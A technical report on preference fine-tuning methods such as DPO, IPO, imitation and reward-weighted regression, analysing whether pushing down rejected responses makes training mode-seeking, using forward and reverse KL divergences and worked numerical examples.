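# Mode-seeking and mode-covering fine-tuning: what pushing down bad responses changes compared with maximum likelihood

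## What is claimed, and what do mode-seeking and mode-covering mean?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Developers start with a model that already writes fluent answers and adjust it using pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another AI system has marked one response as better. The simplest method, imitation, trains the model to reproduce the better responses and discards the worse ones. Other methods also learn from the worse responses, by making the model less likely to write them. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), a widely used method, uses a single loss to raise the probability of the better response relative to that of the worse one.

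Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, claimed that this push-down changes how training redistributes probability. Methods that push down bad responses, or that train on fresh samples from the model itself, quickly concentrate probability on a few of the high-reward responses. Imitation raises all the high-reward responses together, so, they argue, it does not move enough probability onto any of them. They call the fast, selective behaviour mode-seeking and the slow, even behaviour mode-covering. Both terms come from an older discussion in statistics about how to measure the mismatch between two probability distributions, and their meaning there does not fully apply here.

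### The reward and the optimal policy

A language model assigns a probability, π(y|x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, π is called a policy. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference fine-tuning, usually after supervised training on good examples of the task. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one chosen (y_w) and one rejected (y_l), both usually sampled from π_ref.

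Most methods assume that some hidden reward r(x, y) lies behind the labels. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the two:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Only the difference in reward matters. Equal rewards give an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Tajwar and colleagues then take the goal of fine-tuning to be a high reward at a limited distance from the starting point:

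maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref), with y sampled from π

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch whose formula is given below, and β sets how strongly moving away is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model, which is itself trained on the preference pairs, only approximates the true reward. Training without the penalty would steer the model toward responses that the reward model overrates.

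One policy maximises this objective, and it has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) derives the formula by rewriting the objective in terms of a KL divergence between π and π*, plus a constant. The objective is therefore at its maximum when π equals π*.

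As an example of the formula, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference policy gives probability 0.90 to A, which is poor, and 0.08 and 0.02 to B and C, which are both good. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B and C, and β is 0.2. Since exp(1/0.2) is about 148, B's weight rises from 0.08 to 11.9 and C's from 0.02 to 2.97, while A's stays at 0.90. Dividing each weight by the total gives π* = (0.057, 0.754, 0.189) for A, B and C. The objective is 0.10 at the reference policy, 0.49 for a model that always answers B, and 0.55 at π*.

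B stays four times as likely as C at every value of β, because the two have the same reward and the formula multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. With β at 1, the optimum stays near the reference, at about (0.77, 0.19, 0.05). As β shrinks towards 0, it approaches (0, 0.80, 0.20). The optimum therefore favors B over C, an equally good answer, regardless of the training method.

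### Two directions of one divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

KL(P || Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them changes it. With π* as the target, the forward KL is KL(π* || π) and the reverse KL is KL(π || π*). Each weights responses by their probability under the distribution written first. The large terms in the forward KL therefore come from responses that are common under π* and rare under π, while those in the reverse KL come from responses that are common under π and rare under π*.

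A mode is a response, or a group of similar responses, with high probability. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image-generating diffusion models, explains mode-seeking and mode-covering by comparing individual terms in the reverse and forward KL. If the target gives a response positive probability and the model's probability for it approaches 0, that response's term grows without limit in the forward KL but goes to 0 in the reverse KL. *TMPO* concludes that a policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty under a reverse KL.

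The last step goes too far, as the three responses show. Start from π* and drain C, sharing its probability between A and B in proportion:

| Probability left on C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.189 (as in π*) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.000001 | 2.12 | 0.21 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.21 |

C's own term vanishes from the reverse KL, but the terms for A and B rise because they receive the probability C lost. The total is −log(1 − 0.189), about 0.21. So the reverse KL penalizes a missing response by a finite amount. How much this matters depends on whether the model can avoid the penalty.

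Papers use the name "reverse KL" for different quantities. *A Geometric View of Posterior Approximation* (2015) uses it for the divergence whose best fit averages across both modes, which this report calls the forward KL. Papers on language models also often use it for the penalty in the reward objective, KL(π || π_ref), as Lambert does when he describes the standard "KL penalty". That penalty measures distance from the starting model, while the reverse KL in Tajwar and colleagues' argument measures distance from the optimum π*, and a policy can be close to one and far from the other.

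### The textbook picture, and what it needs

The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. In *Training Neural Samplers with Reverse Diffusive KL Divergence* (2024), the target is a mixture of two equally weighted Gaussians, centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 0.01. The model is a single Gaussian, and training can adjust only its mean and variance.

Minimising the forward KL amounts to maximising the average log-likelihood of samples from the target, as *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) notes in the same example. For a Gaussian the solution copies the target's own mean and variance. That gives a wide curve centred at 0, with variance 9.01, and its highest point is in a region where the target has practically no probability. Covering is a generous word for this. *Variational f-divergence Minimization*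 (2019) calls it mean matching, and mentions the suggestion that it accounts for the poor images of some models trained by maximum likelihood. The reverse KL, by contrast, has a minimum close to each peak, where the model fits that peak tightly and ignores the other. Working out both divergences for both fits shows how far apart the verdicts are:

| Fitted Gaussian | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
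| Mean 0, variance 9.01 | 2.7 | 179 |
| Mean 3, variance 0.01 | 899 | 0.69 |

The 0.69 is log 2. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves more generally that if the target's components do not overlap and the model has to be exactly one of them, the reverse KL is −log w, where w is the weight of that component. The heaviest component therefore gives the best fit. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reverse KL is 0.22 for the heavier component and 1.61 for the lighter one. Gradient descent may still settle on the lighter one, because each peak has its own local minimum and the result depends on the starting point.

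The two divergences have different best fits only because the model is too weak to match the target. One Gaussian cannot have two peaks, so any fit is imperfect, and the two divergences penalize the errors differently. A mixture of two Gaussians could match the target exactly, and both divergences would then be zero at that same fit. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) makes the point more cautiously, noting that highly expressive models may weaken both tendencies.

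A weak model is a natural assumption in some areas of language modelling. In distillation, where a small student model learns from a large teacher, Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, use the two labels for the two directions of the KL and stress the student's limited capacity. For reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to a model family that contains the starting policy but cannot reach the ideal one. When β is small, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs closeness to the starting model, so the paper predicts qualitatively that training tends towards narrow policies that score well.

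Tajwar and colleagues instead claim that the two divergences behave differently early in training. Within a few gradient updates, they say, the reverse KL moves probability onto a subset of the responses that the target favours, faster than the forward KL does. They grant that the usual argument for mode-seeking objectives depends on a model that cannot match its target, but their claim does not. Their theoretical model is a softmax (the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities) with a separate adjustable score for every response. It can represent any target, and they expect minimising either divergence to reach π* eventually. They focus on the early updates because practitioners stop training early to avoid overfitting, usually before the loss reaches zero.

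Some work in statistics also studies the path of training separately from its endpoint. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) follows gradient descent on the reverse KL for a two-Gaussian target. One of its models, a two-Gaussian mixture with adjustable means and weights, can match the target.

### Three uses of one word

Authors use "mode-seeking" for at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for another.

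In the textbook account, mode-seeking and mode-covering describe an objective's end point, the distribution at which the objective is smallest. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) defines mode-seeking this way, as a fit that captures one mode of a target that has several. When responses A, B and C each have a free score, neither direction of the KL is mode-seeking in this sense, because both have the same end point, (0.057, 0.754, 0.189).

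Tajwar and colleagues' claim is about how the model changes during training. To check it, one would measure how much probability had left A after, say, ten updates, and whether nearly all of it had gone to B while C's probability stayed the same. The result depends on the starting probabilities and the learning rate, and it can change between the tenth update and the thousandth.

The third use of the word describes the variety of a finished model's outputs. *ARMOR* (2026) tracks both directions of the KL between a model in reinforcement learning and its reference policy. Raising the penalty shrinks KL(π || π_ref) sharply, while KL(π_ref || π) falls much more slowly. The paper interprets this gap as a sign that the model has dropped other reasoning paths that would have generalised, and attributes the loss to the mode-seeking nature of the reverse KL. One could check such a claim by sampling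 many responses to the same prompt and counting the distinct approaches.

The three do not always occur together. In the example, a model trained perfectly to π* writes B four times as often as C. Its answers are concentrated because of the reference policy and the reward, and minimizing a forward KL with the same target would lead to the same distribution. A model that is strongly mode-seeking along the path may still recover C if training continues. If training stops early, how varied its answers are depends on the path.

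By Pinsker's inequality, a KL below δ in either direction keeps every probability within √(δ/2) of its target. A forward or reverse KL of 0.02, for example, keeps every probability within 0.1. *TMPO* shifts from one use of the terms to another when it presents the forward bound as a guarantee of diversity that reward maximisation with a reverse KL cannot offer. Since the two bounds are the same, a difference in variety has to come from a loss that is still well above zero, or from a different target.

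A mode-covering loss covers only the modes of its target distribution. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that, for mixtures of Gaussians, a model trained with forward KL on data from only some of the modes ends with all its weight on those modes. Similarly, if C never appears among the chosen responses, the loss for training on them does nothing to preserve C's probability.

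### The methods under comparison

Tajwar and colleagues classify the methods by three properties. On-policy sampling means training on fresh responses drawn from the current policy, whereas an offline method uses a fixed dataset. Sample reuse means making more than one gradient update on the same fresh response. A negative gradient is a term that multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by a negative number, which pushes that response's probability down. Imitation can also lower a response's probability, because probabilities sum to one and raising one response lowers the total for the others, but it has no term that specifically pushes down the rejected response.

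Pref-FT is supervised training on the chosen response of each pair. Best-of-N draws N responses, scores them and trains on the best one. With N = 10, as in the paper's toy experiments, the draws from the example's reference policy include B or C about 65% of the time. The other 35% of the time, A is the best response drawn, so the model trains on it. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps every response and weights its log-likelihood by exp(r/β). In the example, A gets weight 1 and the good responses get 148, so a poor response still has a small positive weight. All three methods are forms of filtered supervised learning, meaning maximum likelihood on responses that a developer has selected or weighted by quality.

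DPO has no separate reward model. It treats β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] as the reward of a response, puts this into the Bradley-Terry formula, and maximises the probability of the observed labels:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Its gradient raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) uses the same difference of log-ratios, without the factor β, and penalises its squared distance from a fixed value, 1/(2τ). With τ = 0.05, as in the toy experiments, that value is 10, which asks for the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to grow by a factor of about 22,000. Once the gap exceeds the fixed value the gradient changes sign, so IPO has a built-in stopping point that DPO lacks.

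REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, samples responses from the current policy and changes each one's log-probability in proportion to its normalised reward, which is the reward minus the batch average, divided by the standard deviation. At the starting point of the example, the average reward is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so B and C get a coefficient of +3 and A gets −0.33. No raw reward is below zero, so the negative gradient comes entirely from normalisation. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) is similar but makes several updates on each batch, and it limits the influence of a response once the current policy has moved too far from the one that produced it. When either algorithm is used on language models, a reward model trained on the preference pairs scores the responses, so fresh samples add no new human judgements.

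The paper's classification also includes two less familiar methods. Binary FeedME is a supervised relative of Pref-FT, and ReST repeatedly samples responses and trains the model to imitate the best ones.

| Method | On-policy sampling | Sample reuse | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| REINFORCE | yes | no | yes |
| DPO, IPO and variants | no | not applicable | yes |
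| Pref-FT, Binary FeedME | no | not applicable | no |
| Offline RWR, offline best-of-N | no | not applicable | no |
| ReST, online RWR, online best-of-N | yes | yes | no |

By this classification, DPO and Pref-FT differ only in the last column, so they are the obvious pair for testing the effect of pushing down bad responses. The columns don't show that DPO, unlike Pref-FT, also measures both responses against the reference policy and makes smaller updates on a pair as the gap between the two responses widens. For a tighter comparison, Tajwar and colleagues also built a variant of best-of-N by adding a term to the original loss that lowers the log-probability of the other N − 1 responses. Because a log-probability can fall without limit, they applied this term only to responses whose probability was still above a threshold.

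## Which objectives are exactly a forward or a reverse KL?

A KL divergence compares the model with a target distribution, and the choice of target matters at least as much as the direction. Papers on fine-tuning often assign one direction of the KL to a whole family of methods. For example, *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (Jha, Liao and colleagues, 2026) introduces supervised fine-tuning as a mode-covering forward-KL objective and reinforcement learning as a mode-seeking reverse-KL objective, without naming a target distribution for either.

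Tajwar and colleagues supply the missing distribution in Lemma 6.3 for imitation and Lemma 6.1 for reinforcement learning. They acknowledge that DPO does not minimise a reverse KL and give a separate argument for it in Lemma 6.2.

### Imitation and the filtered distribution

Lemma 6.3 is about offline methods that take responses from the reference policy, give each one a weight F(x, y) of zero or more, and maximise the weighted log-likelihood. For a single prompt the loss is

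loss = −Σ π_ref(y|x) F(x, y) log π(y|x)

In Pref-FT and best-of-N, a response enters the training data only if it beats the other draws, so F is an average over what those other draws might have been. The products π_ref · F do not generally sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z_F(x), gives a proper distribution:

π_F(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) F(x, y) / Z_F(x)

Substituting this into the loss gives

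loss = Z_F(x) · [ KL(π_F || π) + H(π_F) ]

where H(π_F) is the entropy of π_F. The entropy does not depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the KL. The target comes first in that KL, which makes it a forward one.

Imitation therefore covers π_F, the distribution that remains after filtering. Tajwar and colleagues prove their result only for a divergence against π_F, although their main text describes it as one against the optimal policy, π*. The two distributions are the same when F equals exp(r/β), up to a factor that is constant for each prompt, with the same r and β as in the objective. Offline RWR uses these weights, so it minimises a forward KL to π*. Pref-FT and best-of-N generally have other targets. Each of these is still an optimal policy in a loose sense, because π_F maximises the penalised objective when the reward is log F and β is 1.

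The factor Z_F(x) stays in the loss and weights some prompts more than others. In RWR with β = 0.2 and rewards of 0 and 1, Z_F is 15.7 for a prompt that the reference policy answers well 10% of the time, and 2.5 for one it answers well 1% of the time. The easier prompt therefore counts about six times as much. In a real network, all prompts share the same parameters, so the harder ones have less influence on the result. The weighting would not change the optimum of a model that could set the score of every response to every prompt independently. Pref-FT and best-of-N avoid the problem because they contribute one training response per pair or batch, which makes Z_F equal to 1 for every prompt.

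### The ceiling on filtered learning

Suppose both responses in a preference pair are independent draws from π_ref. A given response y can enter Pref-FT's training data as either of the two draws, and it does so when it beats the other one. The target is therefore

π_F(y) = 2 · π_ref(y) · w(y)

where w(y) is the chance that y wins against a random response from π_ref. Since w(y) cannot exceed 1, no response can more than double its probability, however high its reward.

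*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the general form of this limit. Its motivating example is an image generator that offers a user several pictures, where the user's favourite is used to train later models. If the user picks one of K samples according to the Bradley-Terry formula extended to K options, training on the picks multiplies the probability density of each output by a factor between 0 and K.

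*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact distribution of best-of-N responses, in which no response is more than N times as likely as under the reference policy. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives a simpler expression that is exact when ties have zero probability. It multiplies the reference density by N · q^(N−1), where q is the response's reward quantile under the reference policy. With N = 10, a response at the very top becomes ten times as likely, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and one at the median about a fiftieth as likely.

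The table applies these definitions to responses A, B and C, which start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. The figures are calculated from the definitions, and no paper reports them. "Perfect labels" means that a good response always beats a poor one, and that two responses of equal quality each win half the time.

| Training data | A (poor) | B (good) | C (good) | Gain for B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
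| Chosen responses, Bradley-Terry labels | 0.858 | 0.113 | 0.028 | 1.4 times |
| Chosen responses, perfect labels | 0.810 | 0.152 | 0.038 | 1.9 times |
| Best-of-10 | 0.349 | 0.521 | 0.130 | 6.5 times |
| RWR with β = 0.2, which gives π* | 0.057 | 0.754 | 0.189 | 9.4 times |

A model that fits the chosen responses exactly still gives the poor answer 81% of the time with perfect labels and 86% of the time with Bradley-Terry labels. Best-of-N would need an N of about 27 to come close to π* here.

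Besides the limit on each response, there is a limit on the total distance from the reference. Theorem 3.1 of *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) bounds the KL from the best-of-N distribution to the reference by log N − (N−1)/N. The bound is 0.19 for N = 2, which corresponds to Pref-FT with perfect labels, and 1.40 for N = 10. In the example, the KL from π* to the reference is 1.96, so neither filter can reach π*.

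If a developer trains on chosen responses until the loss stops falling and A is still at 0.81, that is because the target gives A a probability of 0.81, not because the loss is mode-covering. A reverse KL to the same target would also end at 0.81, because a model with free scores can match the target exactly. The filter has not spread probability more evenly among the good answers either, since B is four times as likely as C in every row of the table.

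The doubling limit applies to the distribution that produces the training data, but a real dataset may contain only one pair per prompt. A large model trained for long enough could memorise the chosen response and give it a probability near 1, whatever its probability under the reference policy. The limit also assumes that the reference policy wrote both responses. In the UltraFeedback experiment of Tajwar and colleagues, the responses came from models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The filter then multiplies the probabilities under those other models, so a response that is rare under π_ref can gain far more than a factor of two.

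Testing whether the direction of the KL matters requires holding the target fixed, and Sessa and colleagues come close to doing so. Their best-of-N distribution can be the target of either divergence. Fine-tuning on best-of-N samples minimises the forward KL to it. Minimising the reverse KL amounts to a policy-gradient method whose reward depends on a response's rank among reference samples, with β = 1/(N−1). They trained T5 language models on summarisation with N = 8, using the forward KL, the reverse KL, and an equal mixture of the two. The forward-KL model lagged behind the other two in the reward quantile of its summaries, so something other than the ceiling slowed it down.

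The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of KL direction, because the forward-KL model learned from the reference policy's samples and the reverse-KL model learned from its own. Reverse-KL training also estimated each quantile from 16 samples and left out a correction term, so its target only approximately matched the forward-KL target.

### Reinforcement learning and the optimal policy

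Lemma 6.1 begins with the formula for π*, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log Z(x) + β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Putting this into the objective of penalised reinforcement learning makes π_ref cancel:

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π || π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, so maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π || π*), a reverse KL whose target is the optimal policy. The penalty for distance from π_ref is now part of π*, so the proof leaves no separate regulariser, despite the lemma's wording of a "regularized version" of the reverse KL.

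The example confirms the identity. With β = 0.2, β log Z is 0.551. The reverse KL from the reference policy to π* is 2.256, and 0.551 − 0.2 × 2.256 gives 0.10, the value of the objective at the reference. A model that always answers B has a reverse KL of 0.282, so its objective value is 0.551 − 0.2 × 0.282, or 0.49.

The identity holds only when the loss includes the penalty. When β is zero, the objective is the expected reward. Every policy that gives only top-reward answers maximises it, so there is no single π* to measure a distance from. The identity also applies to the expected loss, whose gradient these training algorithms don't follow exactly. REINFORCE here divides rewards by their standard deviation in each batch, which changes the balance between reward and penalty. PPO limits individual updates, so it only approximates the exact gradient.

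The direction of the KL can make a large difference only while the model is still far from its target. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) works through the classical result that the gradients of the forward and reverse KL agree to first order when π is close to the target and the source of the training data stays fixed. For example, moving 0.01 of probability from B to A at π* gives a forward KL of 0.00085 and a reverse KL of 0.00090.

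### Weighted likelihood on the model's own samples

According to Lemma 6.1, on-policy weighted-likelihood methods such as online RWR also optimise a reverse KL to the optimal policy. The proof does not derive this. It starts from the statement that these methods and on-policy reinforcement learning share one loss, the penalised reward, and the rest of the proof concerns that loss.

Elsewhere in the paper, Tajwar and colleagues give the weighted methods a different objective, the weighted log-likelihood of a batch just sampled from the model. This is the loss of Lemma 6.3 with π_old, the policy that generated the batch, in place of π_ref. The same algebra gives a forward KL to a distribution proportional to π_old · F.

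Training on fresh samples from the model does not by itself reverse the KL, because who writes the text and which direction of the KL the loss uses are separate choices. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) show this for distillation in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*. Either the student or the teacher can write the text, and the loss can compare their next-token distributions using either direction of the KL. They trained a small student on mathematics problems in all four combinations. With the other choice held constant, letting the student write the text raised its average accuracy by 1.80 points, and using the reverse KL raised it by 2.45. These gains may not carry over to preference datasets, which do not contain a teacher's full distribution over next tokens.

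The equation in Lemma 6.1 has some justification for a single update. *An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) shows that, if all rewards are positive, a REINFORCE update is exactly one gradient step on a forward KL whose target is the current policy multiplied by the reward and renormalised. Calling that update mode-seeking or mode-covering adds nothing, because the policy-gradient and forward-KL steps are identical.

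The negative gradient makes no difference to that step on average either. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a policy's own samples, so subtracting the mean from all the weights leaves the expected update unchanged. With weights of 1 for A and 148 each for B and C, for example, the average under the reference policy is 15.7. All the weights are positive, but the expected update to A's score is still negative, at 0.90 × (1 − 15.7), or about −13. Subtracting 15.7 from each weight would give A an explicit negative coefficient, but it would leave the expected step the same and mainly reduce sampling noise.

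The step still does not follow the objective of Lemma 6.1, because it increases the expected value of exp(r/β) without any penalty for moving away from π_ref. At the reference policy in the example, the penalty has no gradient, so both updates move the three scores in the same direction. At π*, the gradient of the penalised objective is zero, but the weighted-likelihood step continues to move probability from A to B and C.

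The methods also differ when the same batch is used for more updates. Weighted likelihood has a definite end point, the distribution π_old · F after renormalising. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish the algorithm that solves this fit completely from ordinary REINFORCE, which takes one gradient step and then samples again. If a developer keeps the centred weights and repeats the update without any limit, the loss has no minimum, because the term for A keeps lowering it as A's log-probability falls. The negative coefficients, which cancelled out of the expected first step, therefore affect the updates from the second step onward. PPO guards against this unbounded decrease by limiting each response's influence.

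### Repeated filtering

A method that uses only forward-KL fits can still concentrate a model strongly. Suppose RWR fits its target completely in each round, then draws fresh samples from the fitted policy. The first round gives π*. The second multiplies π* by exp(r/β) and renormalizes, which gives (0.0004, 0.800, 0.200). After t rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(t·r/β), which is the optimal policy for a penalty of β/t. Ferbach and colleagues obtain the same correspondence for curated images, in the limit where the user chooses among very many samples.

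Repeated weighting compounds small differences in reward. If two responses have rewards of 1 and 0.9 and β is 0.1, each round multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e, about 2.7. Starting from equal probabilities, the better response has 73% of their combined share after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. After five rounds the ratio is about 148 and the share is over 99%. At the optimum of the penalised objective with β = 0.1, the share is only 73%. A gap of 0.1 may be no more than an error in the reward model, so repeated weighting can make the policy strongly favour one response because of a small error.

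The speed depends on the weights. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) analyse a version whose weight is the positive reward itself, without the exponential. Each round then multiplies the ratio by only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so the ratio takes 48 rounds to reach 148. They prove that the policy still ends with all its probability on the best actions, provided that it can represent every distribution and fits each round exactly.

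The limit on Pref-FT applies to each round separately, so fresh samples also let it go further over several rounds. Sessa and colleagues point out that taking the best of N samples from a distribution that is itself the best of N is the same as taking the best of N² from the original. Five rounds of imitating the winner of each pair, with perfect labels and new pairs each round, therefore amount to best-of-32. In the example, A's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and then 0.03, which is below its probability under π*. No step pushes down a rejected response or minimises a reverse KL. A gain from on-policy weighted likelihood is therefore weak evidence for the reverse-KL explanation, because repeated multiplication would also produce it.

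The concentration favors outputs with higher reward but preserves the ratio between outputs with equal reward, so B and C stay at four to one. Ferbach and colleagues prove that repeated curation converges to the initial distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs, provided those outputs had nonzero probability initially. The proof by Štrupl and colleagues covers decision problems with many steps, but it does not establish how the policy divides its probability among equally good actions.

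These results assume exact expectations. With finite batches, training can lose a good response by chance. A batch of 50 draws from the reference policy contains no C 36% of the time. A full fit to that batch sets C's probability to zero, and no later round can raise it again. A real model would not fit so exactly, but a response that it samples very rarely has few chances to gain probability.

Mixing in data from the starting model protects against the accidental loss and the steady concentration. Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop in which a fixed share of each round's training data comes from a reference distribution and the rest from curated samples. With equal shares, no response can fall below half its initial probability. With pairs and perfect labels, A in the example would settle at about 0.68, compared with zero without reference data. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that,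 when the loop starts from the reference distribution, the expected exponentiated reward stays above its starting value, so the model keeps some of the improvement.

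## Does a negative gradient turn DPO into a reverse-KL objective?

Tajwar and colleagues group DPO with reinforcement learning as a mode-seeking method because it has a negative gradient, although they grant that it does not minimise a reverse KL. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) seem to conclude the opposite. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, they argue that DPO minimises a forward KL to the optimal policy and therefore misses that policy's modes. Both papers offer proofs, but each proves less than its label for DPO suggests.

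### The gradients of DPO and IPO

Write g_w for the gradient of log π(y_w|x) with respect to the model's parameters, and g_l for the gradient of log π(y_l|x). A small step along g_w makes the chosen response more likely, and a small step against g_l makes the rejected one less likely. Let h be the expression inside σ in DPO's loss, which is the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the two responses. The gradient of the loss is then

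−β σ(−h) (g_w − g_l)

Training moves against this gradient, so it adds g_w and subtracts g_l with the same weight, βσ(−h). The factor σ(−h) is the probability, under the policy's implied rewards, that the rejected response is preferred. At the start π equals π_ref, so h is 0 and the factor is 0.5 for every pair. It rises towards 1 for pairs the model ranks badly wrong and falls towards 0 for pairs it already separates well.

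IPO has the same vector with a different weight. If u is the difference of log-ratios without the factor β, the gradient is

2 (u − 1/(2τ)) (g_w − g_l)

With τ = 0.05, IPO's update starts with a weight of 20 on g_w − g_l, and this weight shrinks steadily to zero at u = 10, where IPO stops. For DPO with β = 0.1, the factor σ(−h) has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.27 at u = 10.

### What Lemma 6.2 proves

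Lemma 6.2 of Tajwar and colleagues covers every method whose update has the form

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η E[c₁ g_w − c₂ g_l]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, η is the learning rate, and c₁ and c₂ are nonnegative weights that may depend on the prompt and the pair. Setting c₂ to zero gives weighted maximum likelihood. In DPO, both weights equal βσ(−h). IPO also fits this form until a pair passes the stopping point, after which IPO's weights become negative.

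The lemma concerns the margin, ω = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x). According to the lemma, for every model and every step, there is some dataset of chosen and rejected responses for which the expected margin after the step is at least as large with c₂ > 0 as with c₂ = 0. If the expected inner product of g_w and g_l is zero or negative at all the parameter values that training passes through, the push-down also leaves the chosen response at least as likely, and the rejected one at most as likely, as training without it would.

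The proof approximates the effect of one small step. The log-probability of the chosen response changes by η(c₁‖g_w‖² − c₂ g_w·g_l), and that of the rejected response by η(c₁ g_w·g_l − c₂‖g_l‖²). The margin changes by the difference between the two. Subtracting the same expression with c₂ = 0 leaves the part that comes from the push-down:

extra margin = η c₂ (‖g_l‖² − g_w·g_l)

The paper's appendix has c₁‖g_l‖² − c₂ g_w·g_l in its place. This appears to be a slip, because the preceding line correctly has c₂ in front of ‖g_l‖². The appendix also first writes the update with a minus sign where the lemma has a plus, then continues as if it were a plus.

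Neither error affects the conclusion. If the extra margin were negative for every possible rejected response, g_w·g_l would be larger than ‖g_l‖² for each of them, and therefore also on average over responses drawn from the policy. But g_l averages to zero over those responses, so g_w·g_l does too, and the average of ‖g_l‖² cannot be negative. At least one rejected response must therefore widen the margin or leave it unchanged. The corrected expression also makes the argument more general, because c₂ is a common factor and may differ from pair to pair, while the printed version works only if c₁ and c₂ are constants.

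The argument is weaker for many updates than for one. Tajwar and colleagues use induction to compare a whole training run with the push-down to one without it. The proof uses the same gradients for both runs, but after the first update their parameters differ, and so do their gradients. The proof therefore covers only one small step from a shared starting point. The claim may also require different rejected responses at different steps, whereas an offline dataset is fixed.

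For a model with a separate score for every response, we can calculate both conditions exactly. The expression in the brackets becomes 1 − π(y_l) + π(y_w), which is positive, so pushing down any rejected response widens the margin. The inner product g_w·g_l becomes Σπ(y)² − π(y_w) − π(y_l), which can have either sign. In the running example, the reference policy puts 0.90 on the poor response A and 0.08 and 0.02 on the good responses B and C. When B is chosen over A, the inner product is −0.16, so pushing A down raises B's probability. When B is chosen over C, it is +0.72, and pushing C down cuts the rise in B's log-probability by 43% because it mostly raises A's probability. In a network with shared parameters, pushing down the rejected response can lower the chosen response's log-probability by more than pushing up the chosen one raises it, making the chosen response less likely overall.

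None of this involves a target distribution, so the lemma cannot establish a link to a KL in either direction. It also doesn't compare good responses with each other. Demonstrating mode-seeking during training would require showing that B gains at C's expense, or at least much faster than C. A wider margin over A is equally consistent with B and C rising together. Before stating the lemma, Tajwar and colleagues claim that the probability taken from rejected responses goes mainly to whichever response is already most likely, but the proof does not cover where it goes.

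### Why DPO and imitation start in the same direction

Comparing DPO with Pref-FT directly gives a clearer view of what the push-down adds. The comparison follows from the definitions. For any pair,

g_w = ½(g_w − g_l) + ½(g_w + g_l)

Pref-FT follows g_w. The first term on the right is half the contrast DPO uses, and the second is the gradient for imitating both responses equally, regardless of which one was preferred.

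Suppose the current policy produced both responses independently. The label decides only which of the two counts as chosen, so the sum g_w + g_l is the same either way. Its expected value is zero, because the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Hence

E[g_w] = ½ E[g_w − g_l]

At the start of training, σ(−h) is 0.5 for every pair, so DPO's expected step is (β/2) E[g_w − g_l], which equals β E[g_w], or β times Pref-FT's expected step. The two methods therefore begin in the same direction for any network and any labels, even wrong ones. On average, pushing down the rejected responses initially changes the policy in the same way as raising the chosen ones.

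In the example with Bradley-Terry labels, imitating the chosen responses and pushing down the rejected ones both change the three scores in proportion to (−0.042, +0.033, +0.008). B gains four times as much as C, which matches the ratio of their starting probabilities, so the push-down does not favour B any more than imitation does.

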